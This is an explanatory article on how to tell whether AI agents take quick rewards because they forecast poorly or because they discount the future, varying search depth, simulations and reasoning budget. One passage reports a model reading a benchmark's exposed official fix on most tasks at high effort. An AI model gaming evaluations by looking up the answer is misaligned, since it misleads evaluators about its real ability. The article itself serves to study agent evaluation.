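# Varying inference-time compute and search depth to test how far ahead AI agents can see

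## How does an AI agent look ahead?

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as choosing moves in a game, steering a robot, or using a language model to operate a computer. Many of its choices are between something good now and something better later. An agent that keeps taking the quick reward may be unable to predict the later one, or it may predict it well but give it little weight. One way to find out is to keep the trained agent fixed and vary only its inference-time compute, the computation it uses while deciding rather than during training. If the agent chooses later rewards more often when it has more compute, poor prediction was probably at least part of the explanation.

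A small decision shows the problem. Option X pays 3 at step 1. Option Y pays nothing until step 4, when it pays 10.

An agent that searches two steps ahead and values rewards equally whenever they arrive picks X, because Y's reward lies beyond its search. An agent that foresees all four steps but multiplies a reward by 0.6 for each step of delay after the first also picks X, because it values Y at 10 × 0.6³ = 2.16 and X at 3. Searching two more steps would make the first agent switch to Y, but no amount of further search would change the second agent's choice. The question is how to tell the two agents apart when both choose X.

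### Horizon and patience

The short-sighted agent has a short planning horizon, which is how far in the future a consequence can lie and still affect the agent's choice through its forecasts. Here the horizon is two steps. The agent does not respond to a later consequence because it does not predict it, or predicts it poorly. The impatient agent has a strong time preference, which means it values a later reward much less than an equal earlier one, even when it foresees both. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), measures this preference. It is at most 1, and it multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay, so a reward r at step t is worth γ^(t−1) × r at the moment of choice. An agent with γ = 1 has no time preference. X and Y are worth the same when 10γ³ = 3, which gives a γ of about 0.67. Below that, even an agent with perfect foresight takes X.

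Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial and reward, often treat the two ideas as one. *POMRL* (2022), for instance, defines an "effective planning horizon" of 1/(1 − γ). By that formula, the impatient agent has a horizon of 2.5 steps, although it foresees the reward at step 4.

The habit has a practical root. A planner that relies on a learned model of the world makes larger errors the further out it looks, and engineers can protect it by giving it a smaller discount factor than the one by which they judge its performance. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) discusses this device, and notes that the best value for the planner rises as more data makes its model more accurate. So a 0.6 in an agent's code may express distrust of distant forecasts and no lack of interest in distant rewards. (Noisy forecasts can also produce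 as-if discounting, behaviour that looks like impatience where the code contains no discount at all.)

### Searching a tree of possible futures

The oldest way for a machine to look ahead is to simulate. Claude Shannon proposed the method for chess in 1950, and Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018) set out its general form in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*. With a fixed depth limit, it works as follows.

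1. The agent expands a tree. From the present situation it simulates each action open to it, then each action open after those, and so on down to its search depth, the number of future steps it simulates before it chooses.
2. It scores the leaves, the situations at which the simulation stopped. If the game is over at a leaf, the score is the real result. Otherwise the score is an estimate, or zero if the agent has nothing to estimate with.
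3. It backs the values up toward the root. The value of a situation s is the best the agent can get there, counting the immediate reward r of an action a and the discounted value of the situation s′ that follows: V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)]. Where an opponent moves, the agent assumes the reply that is worst for itself and takes a minimum.
4. It chooses the first action with the highest backed-up value, carries it out, and starts again with a new tree from wherever it has landed.

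In the example, a search of depth two finds a 3 under X and only zeros under Y, while a search of depth four also finds the 10 under Y. Without discounting, the 10 reaches the root unchanged, so the agent chooses Y. Discounting with γ = 0.6 reduces it to 6, then 3.6, then 2.16 at the root, so the agent chooses X.

Mirrokni and colleagues call a search of depth one "myopic", meaning that the player foresees only the immediate effect of a move. The deepest possible search covers the whole remaining game. Few agents have enough compute for that, because the compute required also depends on search breadth, the number of alternative next actions the agent considers. With a breadth of five, a search tree of depth two has 25 leaves, one of depth four has 625, and one of depth ten has nearly ten million.

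Monte Carlo tree search saves computation by growing the tree unevenly over repeated rounds, or simulations. In each round, the program walks down the existing tree from the root, favouring actions that have done well so far or that it has seldom tried. When it reaches a situation with an untried action, it adds that action to the tree as a new leaf. In the classic version, which *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes, the program scores the leaf by playing on with random or semi-random moves and recording the result. Newer versions estimate the score with a neural network instead. Finally, the program uses the score to update every situation on the path back to the root.

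Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced the game-playing system MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero searches in this newer way, using a model of the game that it has learned. It ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games, and it favours the action that the simulations visited most. The experimenter sets the number of simulations, which *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists as one meaning of "search budget", but does not directly set the depth, which depends on where the simulations go.

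### Deliberating in text

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes each token from all the text so far, so a conclusion it writes early can affect what it writes later. According to *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), these models keep their thinking tokens separate from the answer, and their developers train them further with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek R1's training rewarded correct final answers. The reasoning budget is the number of tokens the model may write, or does write, before it answers.

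The text a model writes in this process doesn't have to be a search. When choosing between X and Y, the model might note in one line that Y yields more in the end, or it might write a thousand tokens without mentioning step 4.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much search a language model's written reasoning contains. The study had language models play four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns, and collected the full reasoning of 14 of them. GPT-5 then listed every move considered in each text and arranged the moves as a tree, whose depth is counted in plies (a ply is one move by one player). The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies depending on the model, compared with an earlier estimate of four to six for human players of the same game. The formula that best fit the models'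 actual moves ignores everything in the tree beyond the first ply. A language model can therefore write about a distant consequence without the consequence affecting its choice, and in that case its planning horizon, as defined above, is still short.

### What an experimenter can change

Five settings are available to someone who wants to vary deliberation without retraining the agent.

| Setting | What raising it does |
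|---|---|
| Search depth | The agent simulates more steps into the future |
| Number of simulations | The tree grows, and the search procedure determines whether it grows deeper or wider |
| Reasoning budget | The model can write more before it answers, about anything |
| Number of samples | The agent makes more separate attempts or judgements, then picks among them or averages them |
| Extra thinking steps | The agent writes additional rounds of plans or criticism before it acts, with the earlier rounds in view |

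Only increasing search depth necessarily lengthens the future an agent simulates. *HaM-World* (2026) tests this on a planner for simulated control tasks, changing only its horizon and leaving its weights fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four was worse than at the original setting of 6, because errors in the simulated future accumulate. Some agents don't have this setting. DreamerV3, which *HaM-World* uses for comparison, simulates futures only during training and afterwards acts directly on what it has learned.

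With the other settings, extra compute can help for reasons that have little to do with how far ahead the agent looks. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) added tree search to an agent that used GPT-4o to carry out tasks on websites. It separately varied the search's depth and its breadth, which is the number of candidate actions considered at each step. With five candidate actions, increasing the depth from one to five raised the success rate from 32.0% to 37.0%. At depth one, increasing the candidate actions from three to five raised it from 26.0% to 32.0%. These figures are rough because they come from only 200 tasks, but considering more options for the next step seems to have helped about as much as looking four steps further.

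Taking more samples worked in yet another way. The agent scored each web page by asking a language model whether the page was on the way to success. Averaging 20 of these judgements instead of using one raised the success rate from 28.5% to 37.0%. This made the estimates less noisy without changing the limit on search depth.

Of the five, the reasoning budget is the hardest to vary without changing something else. Many language models now have an effort setting that changes how much they reason while the underlying model stays the same. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, varied this setting on eight models and found that it also changes how agents act. Among software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, its average run grew from 14.7 calls to the model at low effort to 28.4 at extra-high. In the benchmark's original form, where the project's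 history could expose the official fix, the same model read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high. A researcher who saw only the better score could easily mistake this change of strategy for deeper thought. Switching reasoning off does not give a clean baseline either. GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, again on tasks it solved either way, so it seems to have compensated for the lack of reasoning by taking more actions.

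Extra thinking steps avoid some of this, provided the experimenter bars the agent from using tools or observing anything new while it takes them.

### Short search, long foresight

Search depth and planning horizon are easy to equate, and for many modern agents that would be a mistake. The reason is step 2 of the search, the scoring of the leaves. An agent can score a leaf with a learned value estimate, a trained guess at the long-run worth of a situation. Its score for a plan of H steps is then

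r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1)r_H + γ^H × V̂(s_H),

where V̂(s_H) is the estimate for the situation in which the plan ends. The simulated rewards cover the near future and the last term stands in for everything after it.

In the choice between X and Y, an agent might search only one step ahead and not discount later rewards. X scores 3, with no later reward to add. Y scores 0 plus the agent's estimate of the value of the situation after Y's first step. If training has taught the agent that such situations lead to a 10, the estimate is near 10 and the agent picks Y. It would also pick Y with a poor estimate of 4. This agent's search depth is one and its planning horizon is at least four, and searching four steps ahead would not change its choice.

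*CarlHOI* (2026) describes a planner for humanoid robots that simulates only 1.5 seconds ahead. A detour around a wall first takes the robot further from its goal, so within 1.5 seconds it can seem to have no benefit. The planner therefore averages five learned estimates of the value of each simulated path's endpoint, adds that average to the path's score, and compares nine candidate commands by their totals. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) states that methods that plan over a fixed, short horizon cannot account for long-term reward, and that adding a value estimate at the end of the plan is one efficient way to include it.

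The deeper an agent searches, the less it relies on its value estimate. *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter* (2018) points out that behaviour depends entirely on the value function when the horizon is zero, and that the planner ignores it when the horizon is infinite. Between these extremes, search can correct a faulty estimate. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a navigation task in which an agent with a value estimate did much better planning five steps ahead than one, but agents planning five and nine steps ahead ended up performing equally well. The estimate accounted for some of the distant consequences, but evidently not all of them.

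A learned value estimate can also make an agent impatient. MuZero's value function predicts a discounted sum of future rewards, so the estimates used in its search already include the discount factor chosen for training. An agent with γ = 0.6 and a perfectly accurate estimate that searches one step ahead scores Y at 2.16, so it takes X.

### METR's "time horizon"

The phrase "time horizon" has a separate meaning in language model evaluation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses it for the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert takes. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, the organisation times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the AI agent on the same set. It then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time and finds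 where the curve crosses 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's evaluations of public models to November 2026.

The time horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage. It does not measure how long the agent works, which is usually several times less than a human would take, or how far ahead the agent looks. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because the models perceive screens poorly, which is a different problem from failing to foresee consequences. A long task may also require little foresight at any single decision if a failed test reveals each mistake soon after the agent makes it. METR's tasks also have clear criteria for success and offer no smaller reward for stopping early, so an agent could finish day-long programming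 jobs and still take the smaller reward of 3 when offered X and Y.

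## Why do choices alone not separate short foresight from impatience?

The agent that searches two steps ahead and the agent with a discount factor of 0.6 both take X, but raising Y's reward from 10 to 20 makes them fairly easy to tell apart. The impatient agent values the new reward at 4.32 and switches to Y, while the short-sighted agent still finds no reward under Y and stays with X. However, forecasts usually get worse gradually the further ahead they reach, instead of stopping at a fixed depth, and an agent with forecasts like that can behave, on average, just like the impatient agent at either payoff.

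### A patient agent with noisy forecasts

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) describes an agent that has no time preference but does not know how large a future reward will be. The agent simulates the reward and gets a signal, s = u + ε, where u is the true value and ε is a random error that averages zero. The variance of the error grows with the delay t. The agent's prior, which is its belief about rewards of this kind before the simulation, is a normal distribution with mean μ.

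By Bayes' rule, the agent's best estimate of the reward is

μ + D(t) × (s − μ), where D(t) = 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance).

D(t) is the weight the agent gives its own simulation. The weight is 1 without noise and 1/2 when the noise variance equals the prior variance. As the noise grows further, the estimate approaches the prior mean μ. The errors average out over many simulations, so the average estimate of a reward worth u is μ + D(t) × (u − μ). If the prior mean is zero, the average estimate is D(t) × u. Because D(t) shrinks with delay, it has the same form as ordinary discounting, even though the agent is perfectly patient.

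When the noise variance grows in proportion to the delay, the weight becomes D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α is the noise variance per step divided by the prior variance. This hyperbola, which psychologists often fit to people's choices, falls steeply at first and then more slowly. A constant discount factor would require the noise variance to grow exponentially, an assumption that Gabaix and Laibson call "heroic".

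Suppose that X gives a reward of 3 immediately, Y gives a reward of 10 after three steps, and α is 1.21. Then D(3) is 0.216, or 0.6³, so the patient agent's average estimate of Y is 2.16, the same value the impatient agent assigns to it. The patient agent's choices vary from one simulation to the next. With a prior mean of zero and a prior standard deviation of 5, it chooses X about two-thirds of the time.

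Postponing both rewards by one step separates these two agents. The one with the constant discount factor still prefers X, valuing it at 1.8 and Y at 1.3. The noisy forecaster now leans toward Y, valuing it at 1.7 and X at 1.4. But an agent that truly discounted rewards hyperbolically would also switch, so the reversal rules out a constant discount factor but not impatience in general.

Gabaix and Laibson's own example is a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving now has a payoff of −2, and hitting the pothole will have a payoff of −4. Most potholes are small, so the driver's prior has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1. At this distance the noise variance is 9, which makes the weight on the signal 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The average estimate of the damage is therefore

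−1 + 0.1 × (−4 − (−1)) = −1.3.

Since −1.3 is better than −2, the driver on average stays on course and suffers the −4. The driver gives this harm full weight but has underestimated it. An observer who knew the true damage might instead conclude that the driver gives less than half weight to harm a few seconds away. With a noise variance below 2, the average estimate would be worse than −2, and the driver would on average swerve.

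With distance, the driver's estimate moves toward the prior mean of −1, whereas discounting moves values toward zero. If the true damage were only −0.5, distance would make it look worse to the driver, at −0.95, while ordinary discounting would make it look milder. An experimenter who rewards an AI agent with points could look for this pattern to tell the two apart, because the zero of the scale is known. In studies of people, the zero of a utility scale is usually harder to establish.

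### What an analyst would conclude

Proposition 4 of the paper shows that short foresight and impatience can account for the same choices. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who observes how often the agent picks the earlier reward, for various rewards and dates, and also sees its choices among lotteries that pay immediately. The scientist fits a probit model, a standard model in which the chooser maximises discounted utility but makes normally distributed errors. The estimated discount function is D(t) divided by D(0), where the division allows for slight noise in even immediate rewards.

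The proof is short. The immediate lotteries fix the utility scale. The agent picks the earlier reward with probability

Φ([D(t) × u_early − D(t + τ) × u_late] / Σ),

where τ is the extra delay of the later reward, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Σ measures how much the noise moves the comparison. The scientist's model has the same formula, with a discount function in the place of D. Setting that function equal to D(t)/D(0) and rescaling the errors therefore fits the data perfectly. Varying one reward while holding the other constant then shows that no other discount function fits.

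More choices of the same kind would only make the scientist more confident. The proof gives the scientist some latitude by allowing a different error size for each pair of dates and measuring rewards from the prior mean. A stricter model might fit badly, but a bad fit alone would not show that the agent's forecasts were the cause.

Telling short foresight apart from impatience requires changing something about the agent's situation. The table lists the main differences that Gabaix and Laibson predict. Its right-hand column assumes accurate forecasts and a stable preference.

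| Change | Patient agent with noisy forecasts | Agent with a time preference |
|---|---|---|
| An offer to remove the early option in advance, for a fee | Declines | Accepts only if it expects its preference to reverse |
| A more familiar kind of task | Chooses the later reward more often | Does not change |
| More time to think | Chooses the later reward more often | Does not change |
| Higher stakes | Chooses the later reward more often, if it can decide how hard to think | Does not change |

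Some evidence from animals and people fits the middle column. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but very little in a foraging task with the same timing. They also cite an experiment in which a compulsory waiting period made people choose more patiently.

Researchers could make all four changes with an AI agent, but the offer of commitment would be the least informative test, because only acceptance would reveal much. An agent with a constant discount factor also declines, since it never expects to change its mind, and so does a hyperbolic discounter that fails to predict its own reversals.

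A better test is to vary how familiar the task is. An experimenter could present the same payoffs and delays once as a well-known game and once as an invented one. If a single discount factor explained the agent's choices, the agent would be equally impatient in both. But a difference might also arise because training gave the agent different preferences in different settings. Letting it practise the invented game would not rule this out, because practice would change its weights and possibly its preferences.

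Varying the time to think suits AI agents best. A person cannot return to the moment before a decision, but identical copies of an AI agent can face the same choice with different amounts of inference-time compute. Researchers also need to rule out the possibility that the agent doubts whether the later reward will arrive at all. Gabaix and Laibson suggest measuring such doubts directly by asking for the probability of payment, and researchers can ask a language model the same question.

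### Many planners and rewards fit the same behaviour

The difficulty of separating short foresight from impatience is one case of a wider problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function, its goals expressed as numbers, from its behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. The planner includes all of the agent's foresight and mistakes. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is almost trivial, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

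Even the short-sighted agent, which keeps choosing X however much Y's payoff increases, fits several descriptions. It may search two steps ahead and value all rewards equally. It may foresee everything but care about nothing after step 2. Or it may be greedy, meaning it considers only the immediate reward of each action, and be rewarded for the act of choosing X. The greedy description fits every agent, because we can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Under that description, even an agent that reliably chooses Y needs no foresight.

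Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out such explanations, even if they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By that measure, the greedy explanation is among the simplest, since it needs little beyond a description of the behaviour. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function gives another explanation about as short as the original, with exactly opposite goals.

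They also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than these, because it has to specify many details of human bias. This argument applies less to a simple search program, whose true planner may take only a few lines of code. The true explanation of such a program may be about as short as its rivals, but choosing the simplest explanation still does not identify it.

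An analyst who is wrong about the reward can also wrongly conclude that the agent is impatient. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) shows that a reward that grows more slowly with waiting produces the same behaviour as faster discounting. An agent that values 10 points barely more than 3 may take X even if it has only a slight time preference.

### When rewards and discount factors can be recovered

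An observer who knows how the agent plans has a much better chance of identifying its reward function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an observer who can place an optimal agent in any environment. This observer can recover a reward function over d situations to within an error ε, using a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of d/ε. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that more environments may not help an observer who doesn't know the planner, because the same ambiguity can arise in all of them.

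Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out what an observer cannot learn about an agent's rewards from its choices in a single environment. The agent plans optimally but chooses with some randomness, favouring better actions according to a known formula. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, there are 30 unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each situation sum to 1, so they supply only 20 independent numbers and leave 10 unknowns, which correspond to the long-run values of the 10 situations. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the agent takes an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads.

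A second agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor can supply the missing equations, and so can the same agent in a sufficiently different environment. Cao and colleagues show that these equations then determine the rewards up to an added constant if the actions have varied enough consequences. However, the observer has to know both discount factors.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) drop that requirement in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*. They find that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward function fits the behaviour, or exactly one fits and it may be false. In their experiments with more than two agents, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward function to fit, so the observer could reject most wrong guesses.

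Economists often want to estimate the discount factor itself. *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) starts from the known result that, without further restrictions, any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1 can explain the same choices, given some set of utilities. Researchers therefore often assume a value, such as 0.95. To estimate it instead, they usually look for something that changes future payoffs but not present ones. For example, the expected quality of future games affects the value of buying a console without changing what it offers today. If buyers respond strongly to that expected quality, they presumably care about the future. Abbring and Daljord show that such variation narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, though not always to one.

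Raising Y's payoff from 10 to 20 is a test of this kind. Such tests can separate the size of a reward from the discount applied to it, but not that discount from a poor forecast. The identification results assume that agents plan optimally or, in Abbring and Daljord's model, have rational expectations about the future. Console buyers who had given no thought to future games would not respond to the games' quality, and the method would classify them as impatient.

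### Inferring goals and limits together

Some methods estimate the agent's planning limits along with its goals. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches until it has used up a randomly drawn budget, carries out the partial plan, and then plans again. In one example, an agent uses its only key to get closer to a blue gem, without realising that it needed to collect two more keys first. An observer who assumed good planning might doubt that the agent wanted the blue gem. The paper's method infers the right goal from the failed plan, but it must be given the possible goals and the general form of the search.

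*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) estimates an agent's inference budget from its actions. An agent may choose an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to reach, but choose the blue one when the route to the orange one is hard to find. Its preference has presumably not changed, so its search must have ended before it found the route. The method assumes that the agent uses an anytime algorithm, which can stop at any moment and still give a usable answer. Running the algorithm once with the largest budget therefore also shows what the agent would do with every smaller budget. The method then finds the goals and the distribution of budgets that together make the observed actions most likely.

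Jacob and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, using search depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. It recovered the depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next actions, compared with 20% for a standard model that treats mistakes as random noise. But the simulated agents followed exactly the planning procedure that the method assumed. Even so, some errors remained, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the inferred rewards, so the method recovered the search depths better than the rewards.

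In human chess games, the budgets inferred with this method rose with players' skill. The method assumes that the agents in a population share one reward function and differ only in their budgets. Chess suits this assumption because both players want to win. But if the agents in a population differed in patience, they could appear to differ in search depth.

People also look further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. Their method learns one reward function and several policies, each explicitly summing rewards over a different number of steps. A separate network sets the weight of each policy in each situation. They fitted the method to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. On new episodes, it predicted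 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

Better prediction is weak evidence that the method has correctly separated foresight from goals. A model that only imitated the participants, with no reward function or planning depth, reached 68.9% and 79.4% accuracy. Kim and colleagues fix the discount factor at 0.99 for everyone, so their method cannot detect impatience. Yao and colleagues instead assume full planning and let the discount factor vary. Because of these assumptions, the same short-term behaviour would tend to lead to an estimate of shallow planning under the first method and impatience under the second.

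The inferred depths are also hard to interpret. Each policy has a learned value estimate for everything beyond its explicit steps, so a shallow policy may still have a long planning horizon. Near other cars, more impulsive drivers shifted further toward the *deeper* policies, while more impulsive pedestrians showed a weaker tendency in the opposite direction. On the highway task, this shift reproduced poorly between training runs, scoring only 0.17 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight and propose to test it by manipulating participants' foresight, for instance through time pressure, which should lower the inferred depth if the proxy is sound.

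This check is more exact with AI agents because an experimenter can set the agent's search budget and compare it with an estimate made from the agent's choices alone. The experimenter can also change the agent's rewards while keeping the budget fixed. If the estimated budget changes, the method is wrongly counting a difference in goals as a difference in foresight.

Strictly speaking, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when the experimenter intervenes on compute. Suppose an agent takes X after 100 tokens of reasoning and Y after 1,000. Better forecasts could explain the change, but so could a reward function that treats the reasoning budget as part of the situation and values Y more after long reasoning. To exclude the second explanation, the experimenter has to assume, or show separately, that the extra compute changes the agent's forecasts but not its goals.

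## What should happen to choices as compute rises?

Suppose for now that extra compute improves an agent's forecasts and changes nothing else. If the agent's forecasts were noisy, its choices should shift gradually, at a rate we can calculate. If its search stopped too early, its choices should change abruptly at the depth where the search first reaches the later reward. If it already foresaw everything but was impatient, its choices should not change.

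### Averaging more simulations

The patient agent with noisy forecasts gives its simulation of a later reward a weight of 1/(1 + αt), where t is the delay and α measures the noise. With more compute, it could simulate the same reward several times and average the results. Gabaix and Laibson note in a footnote that averaging n simulations divides the noise variance by n. The weight then becomes 1/(1 + αt/n) if the simulations' errors are independent, because an error they all share does not average out.

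An agent might have noisy forecasts and a time preference as well. Its weight on a later reward would then be

δ^t / (1 + αt/n),

where δ (delta) is its true discount factor. Extra compute raises n, which shrinks the denominator and leaves the numerator alone. With unlimited compute the weight approaches δ^t, so whatever discounting remains is preference. This combined formula is an illustration built on Gabaix and Laibson's model, not a published result, and the worked examples below are illustrations too.

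The formula has a precedent in research on people. In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova asked people to divide a tedious counting task between two work periods, and made some of them wait before deciding. In the appendix, they write the discount factor of those who decided at once as S × β × δ, where β is an extra preference for the present, δ is ordinary discounting, and S is the additional discounting from too little deliberation. For those who had to wait, S drops out. The estimated factors were 0.968 without the wait and 1.151 with it, which puts S at about 0.84. Neither factor differed significantly from 1, so the estimate is weak evidence, but the study follows the same logic of keeping the preference terms constant, changing the deliberation, and attributing the difference to foresight.

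The same appendix calculates the effect of adding a second simulation, but its formula gives the second signal slightly too much weight. If one simulation should get a weight of 1/3, two together should get 1/2, but the formula gives 5/9.

### A reward of 10 now or 20 later

For example, an agent might choose between a reward of 10 now and a reward of 20 after 20 steps, with α = 0.1 and a prior mean of zero. The agent knows the immediate reward exactly.

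A patient agent with one simulation gives the later reward a weight of 1/(1 + 2), so on average it estimates that reward at 6.7 and takes the earlier reward of 10. With two simulations the average estimate is 10, which equals the earlier reward. With four it is 13.3, and the agent waits.

An impatient agent with perfect foresight behaves the same way at first. If its discount factor δ is about 0.947, then δ^20 is about 1/3, and it also values the later reward at 6.7. But its estimate has no noise to average away, so the value stays at 6.7 however long it computes.

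A mixed agent has the same noisy forecasts and a milder time preference, with δ^20 = 0.6. It values the later reward at 4 with one simulation, 8 with four and 10 with ten. With more than ten, it prefers to wait. If the later reward is 15 instead of 20, the agent can never value it above 0.6 × 15 = 9, so it never chooses to wait. Its forecasts improve just as much, but an observer can't detect the improvement from this choice.

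In general, an agent with an early reward E and a later reward L switches, on average, when n exceeds

αt × E / (δ^t × L − E).

If δ^t × L is no larger than E, no amount of compute is enough.

These are averages, and any single choice also depends on the errors in that run's simulations, so the share of longer-term choices changes smoothly with compute. The table shows this response curve, calculated from Gabaix and Laibson's choice probabilities with an assumed prior standard deviation of 10.

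| Simulations | Patient agent, 20 later | Mixed agent, 20 later | Mixed agent, 15 later | Impatient agent, 20 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| 4 | 76% | 24% | 8% | 0% |
| 10 | 96% | 50% | 13% | 0% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 70% | 15% | 0% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 98% | 8% | 0% |

In the column for a later reward of 15, the share of patient choices rises and then falls. With one simulation, the mixed agent's estimates stay so close to zero that they almost never reach 10. With 20, the agent gives its simulations more weight, but they are still noisy enough that the estimate sometimes exceeds 10. With 100, the estimates settle near 9 and the agent takes the early reward more reliably. An experimenter who stopped at 20 simulations would see the share of patient choices climb from 1% to 15% and might wrongly expect it to keep climbing.

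The number of simulations is also hard to observe in a language model. Another thousand tokens of reasoning might add several simulations or none, so the formula predicts the direction of a response curve plotted against tokens but gives little information about its exact shape.

The shape also depends on how the agent forecasts. In a second model, Gabaix and Laibson suppose that a future outcome has several separate features and that the agent has time to work out only some of them. The agent's weight on the true value is the share of features it has worked out. Working out one feature at delay t takes t steps of thought. If the outcome has six features and lies 20 steps away, 60 steps of thought cover three of them and produce the same tie between 10 and 20, while 120 cover all six. The weight rises in equal steps until it reaches 1, whereas under averaging each further simulation adds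 less than the one before and the weight never reaches 1.

### When more thinking looks less patient

Better forecasts move an agent's estimate toward the truth, and the truth may be disappointing. Suppose that later rewards of a certain kind are usually good, so the agent's prior mean is 15, but this one is worth only 8. With the same delay and noise as before, a patient agent's average estimate is

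15 + (8 − 15) / (1 + 2/n).

That gives 12.7 with one simulation, 10 with five and 8.8 with sixteen. The agent waits for the later reward with one simulation and takes the immediate 10 with sixteen. Anyone who measured patience by how often the agent chose the later reward would conclude that more thinking had made it impatient, but its preferences never changed and its second choice was better.

Gabaix and Laibson use the term "anti-discounting" for the underlying pattern, in which a reward looks better the further away it is. It arises whenever the true value lies between zero and the prior mean. Something similar can happen with harms. In an example they plot, an event is worth −1 and the agent's prior mean is +1. When the event is more than ten steps away, the agent on average expects to benefit from it. At a delay of 20 steps, the average estimate would be +0.33 with one simulation and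 −0.33 with four, so more compute would turn the agent against an option it had been willing to wait for.

Noise can also affect the perceived delay instead of the reward. In *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber (2022) study the hypothesis that noisy thinking leads people to treat different delays as partly alike. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 perceives every delay as halfway between the true one and 10 steps when it thinks briefly, so it treats 2 steps as 6 and 18 steps as 14. If more thought removes the error, the agent will look more patient about a reward 2 steps away, whose weight rises from 0.74 to 0.90, but less patient about a reward 18 steps away, whose weight falls from 0.49 to 0.40.

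A test needs some items where the early reward is the far-sighted choice. Otherwise, an agent that chose the later reward more often as compute rose would appear to have gained foresight, even if the cause was something else, perhaps that long reasoning tends to end in cautious-sounding advice. An agent whose forecasts improve should move toward the early reward on these items and toward the later reward on the others.

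An environment in *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, shows that the two kinds can differ only in the length of a chain. At every step the agent can take 5 points and return to the start of the chain, or move one link towards 100 points at the end. With six links, moving along the chain averages nearly 17 points per step and is clearly the right choice. With 25 links it averages only 4, so an agent maximising only its long-run average should keep taking the 5 points.

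### Searching deeper

Search depth works differently from averaging, because a search without value estimates gives zero weight to anything beyond its last step. A patient agent choosing between X (a reward of 3 at step 1) and Y (a reward of 10 at step 4) therefore picks X up to depth three and Y from depth four onward, so its response curve has a single jump. The agent with a discount factor of 0.6 has a flat curve, because it prefers X at every depth.

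*Human irrationality* (2021) models short-sighted people in the same two ways, with either a lower discount factor or a lookahead of only h steps. The two models coincide when the discount factor is zero and the lookahead is one step, because only the immediate reward then counts.

The jump also assumes that the agent's simulation stays accurate as it looks further ahead. With a 20-step horizon, the planner in *HaM-World* did worse on three tasks, with returns falling by 8.8% to 85.8%. If an agent goes back to choosing quick rewards when it searches very deeply, compounding errors in its model are at least as likely a cause as impatience.

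### Changing the delay

If the search limit keeps an agent from choosing Y, then moving Y's payoff should shift the depth at which the agent switches to Y by the same number of steps. The agent should switch at depth 4 when the payoff is at step 4, and at depth 7 when it is at step 7. Checking for this shift is a stronger test than observing a single jump, which could have many causes.

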